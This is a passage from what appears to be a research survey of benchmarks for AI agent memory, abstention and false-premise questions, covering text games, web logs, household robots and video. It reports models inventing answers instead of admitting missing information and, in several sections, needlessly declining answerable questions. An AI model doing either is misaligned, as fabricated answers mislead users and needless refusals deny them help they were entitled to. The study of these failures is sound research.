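The paper doesn't state $u$. If we weight the question types by their number of templates, a value of about 15% fits most of the overall scores. We can check the formula on the human players, for whom the true counts are known. It gives 3.2% when they could consult the log and 7.7% when they couldn't, and the actual figures were 2.7% and 9.0%. That is close enough to compare systems that differ a lot. These are the estimates for the text games:

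| Model | Method | Single-hop score | Unanswerable score | Needless abstentions, share of all questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In-context | 76.7 | 46.9 | 1% |
| | Mem0 | 43.4 | 92.1 | 38% |
| | LangMem | 42.7 | 87.9 | 12% |
| | A-MEM | 51.4 | 73.5 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | In-context | 52.3 | 49.1 | 10% |
| | Mem0 | 51.4 | 90.4 | 30% |
| | LangMem | 49.0 | 85.3 | 7% |
| | A-MEM | 66.0 | 88.7 | 13% |
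| Qwen3-32B | In-context | 49.0 | 54.4 | 1% |
| | Mem0 | 50.6 | 84.7 | 17% |
| | LangMem | 47.3 | 71.1 | 3% |
| | A-MEM | 66.9 | 81.6 | 6% |

The explanation holds up for Mem0. With GPT-5.1, Mem0 abstained on roughly 52 of every 100 questions, and only about 14 of those 52 were unanswerable. Its abstention precision was therefore about 27%, compared with 15% for a program that always abstains. The exact figures depend on $u$, the share of questions that are unanswerable. Mem0's needless abstentions come to 34% of all questions if $u$ is 14%, and 45% if $u$ is 17%. Needless abstentions for in-context reading stay between 1% and 2% over the same range.

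But this explanation doesn't fit A-MEM, which beat in-context reading with both Qwen models, by 14 to 18 points on single-hop questions and by 27 to 40 points on unanswerable ones. It found more facts and also abstained more often when the log didn't contain the answer. A likely reason, as for GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo, is that the model gets less misleading text, here eight retrieved notes instead of the whole log.

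The disputable labels may also have contributed to in-context reading's low score. A model that has the whole log is best placed to answer "no" or "0" where the benchmark's label is "not answerable". Without the individual replies, we can't tell how much of the low score comes from invented answers and how much from replies like these.

The prompts also differed between the two kinds of game. For the text games, the prompt told the model to reply "not answerable" to any question it found unanswerable. The Crafter prompt also told the model not to guess, and GPT-5.1 got 74.7% of Crafter's unanswerable questions right in context. The extra instruction may have helped, but Crafter's unanswerable questions may just be easier to recognise. People with access to the log got 90.2% of them right, compared with 74.3% for the text games. Running both kinds of game with the same prompt would be an easy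 way to settle this.

### How people did

Eleven people played the text games, usually for about 40 minutes each. They answered the questions twice, first from memory and then with the log open, with 60 seconds per question. They got 23.2% right from memory and 65.6% with the log. On the unanswerable questions, they got 41.8% right from memory and 74.3% with the log.

The score from memory is low mainly because people declined to answer, and some of those refusals were good judgement. People were right on 48% of the questions they did answer. They also seem to have had some sense of which facts they knew. Answers given within 15 seconds were right 56% of the time, compared with 12.5% for answers that took more than 45 seconds.

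Their 41.8% on the unanswerable questions probably understates how often they resisted the false premise, because the benchmark appears to give credit only for "not answerable". Someone asked when they first found a sword they never had might well honestly press "cannot remember" rather than make up an answer.

People with the log open scored 74.3% at spotting unanswerable questions, far above GPT-5.1's 46.9% with in-context reading. On single-hop questions the gap was small, at 80.6% for people and 76.7% for the model. The comparison is loose because the people and the model played different episodes, and the people didn't get the questions about the agent's stated reasons. People can also score higher than 65.6% with the log if they have more time. When Li and colleagues raised the time limit to 180 seconds for five of the games, the score rose to 71.6%. Many of the remaining errors were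 in counting, finding the right step and tracing routes through the map, which are also hard for the models.

Only three people played Crafter, where the overall scores were 15.8% from memory and 59.2% with the log and the saved pictures.

### AMA-Bench, where every question has an answer

Games make it easy to compute answers, but their logs differ from those of agents that write software or query databases. AMA-Bench uses logs from six areas: web browsing, software repair, database queries, games, simulated household tasks and open-ended questions that require tools. Zhao and colleagues had researchers write 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in all, and a second person checked each set. The log contains explicit evidence for the answer to every question. The questions test recall, causes and preconditions, changes of state, and condensing a long stretch of log into the information that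 matters.

With the log in the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered 72.3% correctly and GPT-5 mini 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 51.7% and Claude Haiku 3.5 got 43.6%. These are also models from 2025 or earlier. To compare memory systems, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the answering model throughout:

| Method with Qwen3-32B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 57.2% |
| In-context reading | 51.8% |
| MemoRAG | 46.1% |
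| HippoRAG2 | 44.8% |
| Embedding search | 42.3% |
| BM25 | 34.4% |
| A-MEM | 31.9% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% |
| SimpleMem | 18.1% |

All 13 existing search and memory methods they tried did worse than in-context reading. The average log has about 57,000 tokens, too many for Qwen3-32B's window, so the model often read a log with its middle cut out. Even these shortened logs were more useful than what most of the memory systems kept or found. Their own system, AMA-Agent, did better than in-context reading, but only slightly on recall (62.4% against 61.5%). Most of its advantage came from the other three kinds of question.

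Zhao and colleagues also generated 1,200 questions about simulated worlds, with logs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In-context reading was competitive on the shorter logs, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's held up.

Every question in AMA-Bench is answerable, so the benchmark can't measure abstention, and its scoring favours guessing. Mem0 scored 21%, which means it failed on almost four questions in five, but the score doesn't show whether it reported finding nothing or made up an answer. Mem0 abstained heavily on EMemBench, and a developer tuning it for AMA-Bench would have good reason to train it not to abstain.

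Later studies that reuse the questions have the same limitation. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), for example, compares eight memory systems and an agent that searches files, taking its log questions from the household, web and database parts of AMA-Bench. It also measures cost and delay, which is useful but doesn't distinguish guesses from abstentions. The simulated half of AMA-Bench would be a good place to start fixing this, because the program that generates those worlds has access to their full state and could create unanswerable questions in the same way as EMemBench.

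### Five hundred episodes of web work

LongMemEval-V2 tests whether a memory system can learn how a workplace's websites function from many earlier episodes. Wu and colleagues collected episodes in which agents used a shopping site, its administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a system for office requests. Four students wrote 451 questions about these sites. The smaller version of the test gives a memory system 100 episodes, or about 25 million tokens. The larger version has roughly 500 episodes and 115 million tokens, far more than any of the tested models can read at once.

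The sites are customised versions of public software, and the students kept rewriting questions until strong models could no longer answer from general knowledge. In a pilot without any history, the best of seven models, Kimi K2.5, got 14.1% right. Wu and colleagues then supplied the episodes that contained the answers:

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.6% | 4.5% |
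| The full episodes with the answer | 59.6% | 65.3% |
| Short excerpts around the evidence, plus notes | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| The full episodes as files, read by the coding agent Codex | not tested | 89.7% |

So nearly all of the questions can be answered from the right evidence, and few can be answered without it. This check is useful for any memory test because it catches both broken questions and ones that are easy to guess. But Wu and colleagues left the false-premise questions out of the pilot, so we don't know how often a model would reject a false premise when given the contradicting evidence.

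In the main test, each memory system has to find the evidence itself and pass on at most 200,000 tokens. The same model, Qwen3.5-9B, then answers from that material for every system.

| Memory system | 100 episodes | About 500 episodes | Seconds per question (100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Search over moments from the episodes | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| The same, plus notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 |
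| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 27 |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 |

Searching through files did best, but part of its lead may come from using a stronger model. Codex and AgentRunbook-C used GPT-5.4 mini to find the evidence, while AgentRunbook-R used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. AgentRunbook-C's lead over plain Codex is much smaller on the larger collection, at 1.4 points, but it still took about a quarter less time per question there.

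### A stricter way to score false premises

Wu and colleagues made their false-premise questions by altering ordinary ones. In an invented example, ServiceNow's incident form has a "Resolve" button and its change request form doesn't. A false-premise question could ask what happens when you press "Resolve" on the change request form.

The answering model is told to output "UNKNOWN" instead of guessing if it doesn't know the answer, and to explain why if it thinks the premise is wrong. A judge, GPT-5.2, then compares the explanation with a reference answer. A reply scores zero if it accepts the premise, rejects the premise but answers the question anyway, or says only "UNKNOWN".

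This is stricter than EMemBench, which accepts "not answerable" as an answer. To pass here, a system has to identify what is wrong with the question. It must have found both forms, or at least the change form without the button.

The judge makes one exception and also accepts a reply stating explicitly that the model has no access to the user's particular site and so can't check. This seems too generous, because a model could give this reply to any question without having looked at anything. Qwen3.5-9B scored close to zero without a memory, which suggests that it rarely did so, but a developer could easily train a model to use the phrase.

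Wu and colleagues report scores for static facts, changes of state, workflows and "gotchas" (recurring problems on a site), but no separate score for the false-premise questions. The percentages fit groups of 189, 127, 106 and 29 questions, which add up to all 451, so the false-premise questions appear to be counted under the types of question they were made from. A system that finds facts well but accepts every false premise could still get a good score for static facts.

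Wu and colleagues break down the errors by type. AgentRunbook-R made fewer search and reading errors than simple search with notes, but did no better on false premises. AgentRunbook-C did better than plain Codex on false premises, which the researchers credit to its instruction to look for contradictions and report them to the answering model. This is plausible, but AgentRunbook-C also differs from plain Codex in its summaries and search tools, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

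On the ordinary questions, "UNKNOWN" and a wrong answer both score zero, so a model gains no points by following the instruction not to guess.

### When general knowledge fills in for the record

Wu and colleagues compare their benchmark with five other agent benchmarks and list only EMemBench among them as testing false premises. AgentLongBench, another of the five, is still useful for studying guesses because it measures how much models rely on prior knowledge.

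*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated logs of a puzzle in which an agent has to identify a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game shows which attributes match and whether numbers such as weight should be higher or lower. A second version replaces all the names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84". The clues have the same logical structure, but knowing about Pokémon no longer helps.

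In one task, models must work out the hidden target from all the clues in the log. On shorter logs, GPT-4.1 got roughly 30% to 40% right with the real names. When codes replaced the names, nearly every model dropped to almost zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that models use familiar associations in place of some of the reasoning. A correct answer with real names is therefore weak evidence that the model used the log.

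The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, but the difficulty of a question depended on more than total length. In 128,000-token logs with few turns and long tool outputs, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 68.2% of questions about the game's feedback and 25.3% of questions about the tool outputs. A model had to go through about 540 tokens to collect the evidence for a feedback question and about 11,400 for a tool question.

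Memory systems mostly made results worse here too. Fang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with plain search, A-MEM, Mem0 and MemoryOS. The model did better on its own at most lengths, though MemoryOS gave it a small lead at 32,000 tokens. The researchers point out that every clue is needed to identify the target, so a store that drops even one can make the puzzle unsolvable. When that happens, the system should say that it can't determine the answer, but the benchmark has no questions for which that is the correct reply.

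*Memoria-Bench*, presented in 2026, uses complete logs of research, coding and science agents, some millions of tokens long. Answering its questions requires details that a summary would leave out, for example to combine events over time or track a state through a long run. Both long-context models and memory systems did substantially worse on long, noisy logs. This is consistent with AMA-Bench's finding that compression hurts performance, but it concerns recall, not abstention.

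Su and colleagues evaluated their memory system, S3Mem, on several of these tests. Its small sets of selected events worked well on LoCoMo and on EMemBench's Crafter questions. On AMA-Bench, they found that using more of the log or following links between events still helped in answering questions.

All of these tests also give the system a hint that it might not get in practice. *DolphinBench* (2026) points out that a question such as "What messaging platform does the team use?" reveals that there is a platform and that it matters. Its tests instead tell an agent to post an update in the team's channel, so the agent has to realise that it needs to look something up. An agent with the relevant history must be able to complete each test, and the same agent without the history must fail. The best agent completed 70.67% of the tasks. In this format, the agent guesses by acting, for example by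 posting the update in the wrong place, and it may never be asked a question that would prompt it to say that it doesn't know.

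## Tests on robots and video

A household robot's record consists mostly of pictures, unlike a text game's log, which lists every item the player picked up. A model that answers questions about the robot's record may be using the pictures, or it may just be relying on what homes are usually like. Researchers have been trying to determine which since 2018, but only recently added questions that the pictures can't answer.

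### From exploring a house to remembering it

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) defined the task that later tests build on. An agent starts at a random spot in a simulated house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to work out that the car is probably in the garage, find the garage and look.

A program generated the questions from a list of everything in the house. To ask which room an object is in, it picked an object that occurs only once and looked up the room. Das and colleagues mention in a footnote that the program can also label a question "inapplicable", because the house has no such object, or "ambiguous", because it has several. Later tests used both kinds of question, but this dataset left them out, so an agent never had a reason to abstain.

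*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) found that models given only the question matched or beat the existing agents, even though Das and colleagues had already removed questions whose answer hardly varies between houses. This suggests that removing the most predictable questions isn't enough to make agents rely on what they see. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (2019), which used scans of real homes, also dropped such questions, including which room the shower is in.

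*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into two versions. In the episodic-memory version, the model answers from a stored visual history, as smart glasses would if their wearer asked where the keys were. In the active version, the agent can explore a simulated copy of a real home before it answers. People wrote the 1,636 questions after watching footage of more than 180 places, and the active version reuses 557 of them. Two other people checked each question and removed any that were ambiguous or unanswerable.

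### What common sense earns

Majumdar and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4 without any images and told it to guess where necessary. It scored 33.5 out of 100 on the episodic-memory version. GPT-4V, which saw 50 frames of each history, scored 49.6, and people scored 86.8. (A judge model grades each answer from 1 to 5, so these scores include partial credit.) The supplement to *OpenEQA* breaks down the score without images by type of question:

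| Type of question | Example | GPT-4 without images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | What is on the coffee table? | 15.4 |
| Locating objects | Where are my keys? | 20.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | Can another jar fit on the shelf? | 31.4 |
| Attributes | What colour is the backsplash? | 31.5 |
| World knowledge | Does the house have forced-air heating? | 34.2 |
| State of objects | Is the microwave door open? | 51.0 |
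| Function | Where can I store the house key? | 52.2 |

Many questions about an object's state have only two possible answers, which explains some of the high scores. Others have a usual answer: when asked for the colour of a staircase railing, GPT-4 guessed brown, which is often right. Questions about where things are rank among the hardest to guess, and they are the ones people would be most likely to ask a robot to answer from memory.

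OpenEQA counts an abstention as wrong. When GPT-4 worked from text descriptions of the images, it abstained on 36% to 55% of the questions, depending on the kind of description. Majumdar and colleagues replaced each abstention with GPT-4's guess without any images. For one system, this raised the score from 18.5 to 36.5. Since at most 55% of its replies changed, the guesses must have averaged about 33 points or more, roughly what guessing scores on the whole test. So the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe was large here.

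In the active version, GPT-4V scored 41.8, only 6.3 points higher than GPT-4 without images, which scored 35.5. *ReEXplore* (2025) has since reached 58.3 with GPT-4o, and *HIMM* (2026) lists 58.6 for another system using the same model. Newer models may also be better at guessing, so better use of the images may not explain all of the improvement.

A test can make guessing useless by asking the same question in two places where the answers differ. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) does this in Minecraft. For example, the answer to "Are there cobwebs on the houses to the southwest?" is yes in one world and no in another. With two answer choices per question, GPT-4o got 50.7% right without images and 82.7% with screenshots from a person who had gone and looked. Every question has an answer, so the test doesn't measure abstention, but the same design would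 work for that.

Without such a control, a robot can fail completely at exploring and still get a respectable score. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent an agent using a small Qwen model through simulated houses towards a target object, then asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would have seen along a reference route. The agent never reached the target in 200 attempts. It moved about one metre on average and usually got stuck. It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the same model with no images and 33.0% for random choice. When they replayed the reference route and gave the model the relevant pictures, it answered 57.4% correctly.

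Even that gain is hard to interpret. For questions about how many rooms the route passed through, counting the supplied pictures gives the right answer 59.5% of the time. Evidence that leaves out the decisive step can also be worse than almost no evidence. Some questions about whether an object had disappeared came with pictures from before it disappeared. The model got 39.6% of these right with the supplied pictures, while the agent that had barely moved got 61.8%.

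An agent that has moved one metre should decline most questions about the rest of the house, but Garg and colleagues' test has no option to decline. *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026), a test for drones, gives models "I don't know" as an option when screening its questions, and removes any question that three models all answer correctly from the starting view.

### AbstainEQA

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* presents AbstainEQA, a version of OpenEQA in which the correct response to half of the questions is to abstain. The researchers first showed 50 people without special training short videos of indoor spaces and asked each for ten questions they might ask a robot. Two annotators then tried to answer all 500 questions from the footage, and a third person settled disagreements. They judged that 32.4% of the questions lacked context needed for an answer.

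That is only a rough guide to real use. The participants had just watched the footage, so they knew what the robot had seen. Someone who comes home doesn't know this and may ask about a room the robot never entered, which could make the share higher. But people inventing questions for a study may be vaguer than people who need an answer, which could make the share lower in real use.

For the benchmark itself, annotators rewrote OpenEQA's questions so that the robot should decline them. This gave 1,636 pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable question. The unanswerable questions belong to five types, shown here with the abstention recall of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and of people:

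| Type | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailability | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.30% | 99.10% |
| Actionability limitation | What is inside the closed box? | 60.90% | 98.74% |
| False presupposition | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There is no bear.) | 39.71% | 94.19% |
| Preference dependence | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.12% | 75.23% |
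| Referential underspecification | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.40% | 88.55% |
| Overall | | 42.79% | 91.17% |

The other models did worse. GPT-4o abstained on 32.09% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 28.61%, Qwen3-VL-4B on 27.32%, GPT-5 on 22.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.04%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The standard prompt apparently didn't mention abstaining, so some of them may have interpreted it as requiring an answer.

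GPT-4o is also the judge. It counts a reply as an abstention if the reply contains no concrete answer, so a hedged reply such as "most likely red" counts as a guess. The reason for abstaining doesn't have to be right. The judge agreed with human graders on 92% of replies but missed 15% of the abstentions, so the recall figures may be somewhat too low. In a separate run, about 92% of Gemini's abstentions were on unanswerable questions. It rarely declined a question it should have answered, and its main fault was abstaining too seldom.

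### Prompting, reasoning and fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to make the models abstain more often. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and, in the last row, a simple word-counting program. The paper doesn't include the last column, which can be calculated from recall and precision because exactly half of the questions are answerable.

| Method | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Answerable questions declined |
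|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.6% | 76.9% | 9% |
| Prompt saying that a question may require abstention | 75.9% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Prompt describing the five types | 61.9% | 60.1% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned with the right images | 83.3% | 89.1% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned with random images | 83.3% | 87.9% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned on text alone | 86.1% | 86.8% | 13% |
| Word-counting program | 85.1% | 86.5% | 13% |

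The short prompt raised recall by 47 points, but it also caused a 49-point rise in the share of answerable questions that the model declined. The model declined more often but was no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In the active version, the prompt describing the five types made another system decline practically every question.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. It raised the recall of the smallest Qwen3-VL model from 23.6% to 25.6%, but lowered that of the largest from 31.3% to 21.7%. Gemini's recall fell by one point. The Qwen models abstained less often, but a larger share of their abstentions were correct. A longer chain of reasoning may give a model more chances to find a plausible answer.

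The last three rows cast doubt on fine-tuning's apparent success. The word-counting program, which is given only the question, does about as well as the fine-tuned model. So one can predict most of AbstainEQA's labels from the wording of the questions. Words such as "who" and "design" are much more common in the unanswerable half.

Some of this is legitimate, because a system can learn from text alone that "Is the painting beautiful?" depends on taste. But it has to see the bed to know whether there is a teddy bear on it, so the program shouldn't be able to detect false presuppositions from the text. A score for each type of question would show whether it does, but the researchers give only its overall scores.

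Random images barely changed the model's scores, which is stronger evidence that it uses the shortcut than the shortcut's presence in the dataset. The researchers also give examples where the right reply changes with the scene but the model's reply doesn't. It responded identically to "What shape is the mirror?" in a room with one mirror and a room with several. It declined to name a monitor's brand even when the HP logo was clearly visible. The model had learned which questions sound unanswerable, and users may word their questions differently.

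Any hints in the wording matter less for the untrained models' low scores, because those models hadn't seen the labels and hints could only have made their task easier. For training, though, the dataset needs the design that Shelton and colleagues used, with the same question asked about one scene that contains the answer and one that doesn't. A similar design is planned for AbstainEQA.

There is little evidence yet on newer models. *Semantic Flip* (2026) reran a subset of 380 questions, but with open Qwen2.5-VL models from 2025. The best prompted model, with 32 billion parameters, got an F1 score (which combines abstention recall and precision) of 0.675. A program that always abstains would get 0.667 on the same questions. Adding "let us think step by step" to a more detailed prompt cut recall from 95% to 20%, a much larger drop than in the original study.

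The method in *Semantic Flip* adds a small classifier that decides whether the model may answer. Its training examples include videos from which an image editor has erased the object the question is about, so the same question can be answerable with one video and unanswerable with another. The method reached an F1 of 0.711, with 82% recall, but declined 48% of the answerable questions.

### Video models and the missing cat

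Video models have the same trouble with false premises. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that watched a video with no cat in it. When asked whether there was a cat, the model correctly said no, but when asked what breed the cat was, it named one. The second question didn't prompt the model to check for a cat, even though it could detect that there wasn't one.

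Yoon and colleagues built a dataset, UVQA, by changing one detail in the description of a video, such as an object, its colour or its relation to something else. A language model then wrote a question that fits the false description and explained why the video can't answer it. The test has 300 of these questions and 300 answerable ones. Before training, none of the three models in the main experiment correctly identified any of the unanswerable questions, and moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters in one model family made no real difference.

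A model that learns to refuse may also start refusing questions it used to answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore compare each model's replies before and after training, using three measures:

- **Excessive refusal** is the share of questions the model used to answer correctly that it now refuses.
- **Permissiveness** is the share of answerable questions it used to refuse that it now tries to answer.
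- **Discretion** is the share of unanswerable questions it used to answer that it now refuses.

Excessive refusal is a particularly useful measure because it separates correct answers lost to refusal from questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Permissiveness is probably less informative here, since there are few questions to measure it on when a model rarely refused before training.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good replies, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies.

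| Model | Excessive refusal, fine-tuning | Excessive refusal, DPO | Discretion, fine-tuning | Discretion, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 50% | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| VideoChat2 | 25% | 9% | 85% | 71% |
| VLM-RLAIF | 10% | 8% | 67% | 64% |

After fine-tuning, Video-LLaVA refused to answer half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. DPO avoided most of these refusals but scored 7 points lower on discretion than fine-tuning. DPO seems better for most uses, though a robot that reports on wet floors might need the extra caution of fine-tuning.

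Yoon and colleagues tested a method that needs no training. They had a language model split each question into checks, such as "Is there a cat in the video?", and asked those first. This helped, but less than training did, and evaluation took about six times as much computation.

The trained models may have learned from wording here too. UVQA's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different collections, and a language model wrote the unanswerable ones. A text-only classifier might be able to separate them by style, as one did on AbstainEQA.

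### How much of this is about memory?

A perfect memory wouldn't help a robot decide whether a painting is beautiful or which white cabinet someone means. The first question is an example of preference dependence and the second of referential underspecification. Both are problems with the question, so the robot should ask what the person wants to know. Gemini does worst on these two types, so its overall recall of 42.79% is a poor measure of how well it recognises gaps in its record.

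Information unavailability and false presupposition do concern the record. Gemini's recall on these two types averages 63%, compared with 97% for people and 33% for GPT-5. The closed box is a borderline case. The robot never saw inside it, just as it never saw the bathroom floor, but it would have to open the box to learn what it holds, which AbstainEQA's agents can't do.

In the active version, a robot can respond to missing evidence by searching further, and sometimes it searches for too long. The researchers compared the paths of an agent using GPT-4o on 100 successful runs, once with the original question and once with its unanswerable version. Based on their percentages, 13 of these runs involved unavailable information, and the agent took a longer path in 10 of them. With ambiguous references, it more often took a shorter path, perhaps because it chose the first object that fitted.

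Even the two relevant types test only part of what a memory system does. Many of OpenEQA's histories last only 30 seconds, and the model gets the frames directly, so the test can't show whether a summary would leave out the mug or a search would miss it. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind reset the agent between questions, so they don't show what it would retain over weeks in the same home.

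*Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) covers much longer histories. Its system stores a robot's experience as a tree, with raw images and actions at the bottom and summaries of hours or days at the top. To answer a question, a language model opens the branches that look relevant, and can go down to a single image, for instance to check the colour of a milk carton. On simulated household histories, the share of fully correct answers fell from 57% with 5 episodes to 31% with 100 episodes spanning nearly two months. The test has no separate class of unanswerable questions, and its "no answer" category, which also includes program errors, counts as a failure.

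SpaceReject, from *Semantic Flip*, pairs a long video from a university campus with 270 test questions. The system has to reply with a location to which the robot could guide someone. Half of the questions can be answered from the video. Of the other 135, 68 ask for objects that never appear in it, such as a printer in the seminar room, and 67 ask for things a camera can't measure, such as the temperature of the lab. Three robotics specialists had to agree that each of these 135 questions was unanswerable.

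A wrong guess does more harm here than in a conversation, because the robot may lead someone to the wrong place. Earlier systems always produce a location, and on a related test two of them were off by an average of 28.5 and 21.7 metres. *Semantic Flip*'s classifier finds the five closest matches in the stored video, then decides whether the system may answer from them. Its F1 was 0.956 on SpaceReject, far above its 0.711 on AbstainEQA, but half of SpaceReject's unanswerable questions are about things like temperature, which a system could recognise as unanswerable from the wording alone. The 68 questions about missing objects are a better test of memory, because the system can't tell from the word "printer" whether the camera ever passed one.

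## Experiments that separate storing, finding and reading errors

Suppose someone asks the household robot where the mug was at step 3, and it answers "on the living-room shelf". The memory system may never have stored the mug, the search may have missed the stored text, or the model may have had the right text in its prompt and misread it. An accuracy score counts one error in each case. The answer is

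$$\hat a=\text{Read}\bigl(q,\ \text{Retrieve}(\text{Build}(h_T),q)\bigr),$$

and a test that looks only at $\hat a$ can't tell which function failed. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, make this objection to earlier memory benchmarks.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) separates the functions by replacing them with perfect versions. The agent first answers with its own store and its own search, with accuracy $A_1$. It then gets an ideal search over the same store ($A_2$), and finally the original passages from the history ($A_3$). The total error splits into

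$$1-A_1=\underbrace{(A_3-A_2)}_{\text{storing}}+\underbrace{(A_2-A_1)}_{\text{finding}}+\underbrace{(1-A_3)}_{\text{reading}}.$$

If the three accuracies were 50%, 70% and 90%, storing and finding would each account for 20 points of the error and reading for 10. This split can slightly overstate finding errors, because an ideal search also removes irrelevant text. If the real search found the right passage but the irrelevant text around it distracted the model, the formula counts the mistake as a finding error.

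*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* used substitutions to trace 81% of the loss for text chunks to the search and 80% of the loss for notes to the writing. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions. The answers are random codes, so the models can't guess them, and an abstention scores the same as a wrong code. The study also tested repairs to notes that one model had written and another had to use. Rewriting the notes without the raw history never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it reached with its own notes. With the raw history, the repair worked for 34 of the 48 histories in one direction of the handover.

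*MemTrace* (2026) gave a model the relevant evidence directly, which raised the share of solved cases from 16.9% to 82.5%. The test used only 80 cases, half of which all 13 tested setups had failed, so the usual gain is probably smaller. Like the evidence-only runs on LongMemEval and LongMemEval-V2, this experiment measures the combined effect of storing and finding errors.

### Storing: what HaluMem grades

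HaluMem simulates 20 users who chat with an assistant over many years. It comes with 3,467 questions and a list of 14,948 facts that a memory system should store, including 3,122 updates to earlier facts. After each chat, the benchmark checks which facts the system extracted, whether it made the updates, and whether GPT-4o can answer questions from what the system retrieves, usually 20 memories. GPT-4o also does the grading. The answering model is the same for every memory system, but each system uses its own prompt.

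The medium version has about 160,000 tokens per user. The long version adds unrelated dialogue to reach a million. These are some of the results:

| System and version | Facts stored | Updates made | Answers right | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS, medium | 74% | 62% | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| MemOS, long | 82% | 65% | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| Supermemory, medium | 42% | 16% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
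| Mem0, medium | 43% | 26% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Mem0, long | 3% | 1% | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| Memobase, medium | 15% | 5% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Most of the systems missed more than half of the updates. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to extraction failures, since a system can't properly update a fact it never stored.

The answering prompts call for replies of five or six words and don't invite abstention. The grader still counts replies such as "don't know" as "missing", a category that also includes incomplete answers. Abstention matters more here than in most memory tests because 46% of the questions either concern things the user never mentioned (828 questions) or have a false premise (769).

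On the long version, Mem0 stored only 3% of the facts, yet 28% of the answers were right. Replying "don't know" to everything would already score about 24%, because that is the correct answer to questions about things the user never mentioned. The answer scores alone, which fell from 53% to 28%, would suggest that Mem0 had kept about half of its ability, when it had kept almost none. The questions no longer answered correctly mostly went unanswered rather than getting wrong answers, so GPT-4o usually admitted that information was missing. But storing few facts doesn't always lead to abstention. Memobase stored 15% of the facts on the medium version and still produced wrong answers to 30% of the questions.

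Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction and updating carry over into the answers. This is likely, but their evidence is that systems with better stores also tend to answer better. They did not test the conclusion by swapping in a perfect store. They also don't grade the search separately, so the answer score combines finding and reading errors. *MemReader* (2026) reports a partial counterexample. On HaluMem's medium version, its trained extraction model stored 96.57% of the facts and got 94.55% of the updates right, but MemOS still had the best answers.

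Storing more has a cost as well. HaluMem plants false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. On the long version, MemOS kept 71% of these out-of-nowhere claims and Mem0 kept 12%. Each one could later look like evidence. (Several of the researchers behind HaluMem also worked on MemOS, the system that did best.)

### Finding: when the evidence is related but incomplete

A search that misses the evidence usually returns something similar to it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do with such text. The paper calls a text sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from it, whether or not that answer matches the answer key. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris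 to Marseille. The paper used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, and the model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 hard examples.

They then gave models about 1,450 general-knowledge questions, with up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text, and sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The models are now old, but the change was large for two of them:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
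|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the text often did contain the answer. But on questions with insufficient text, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. They also answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think the models mostly knew the correct answers from training, and some questions had only two possible answers. General knowledge helps much less with questions about an agent's own record, so these figures may not apply there.

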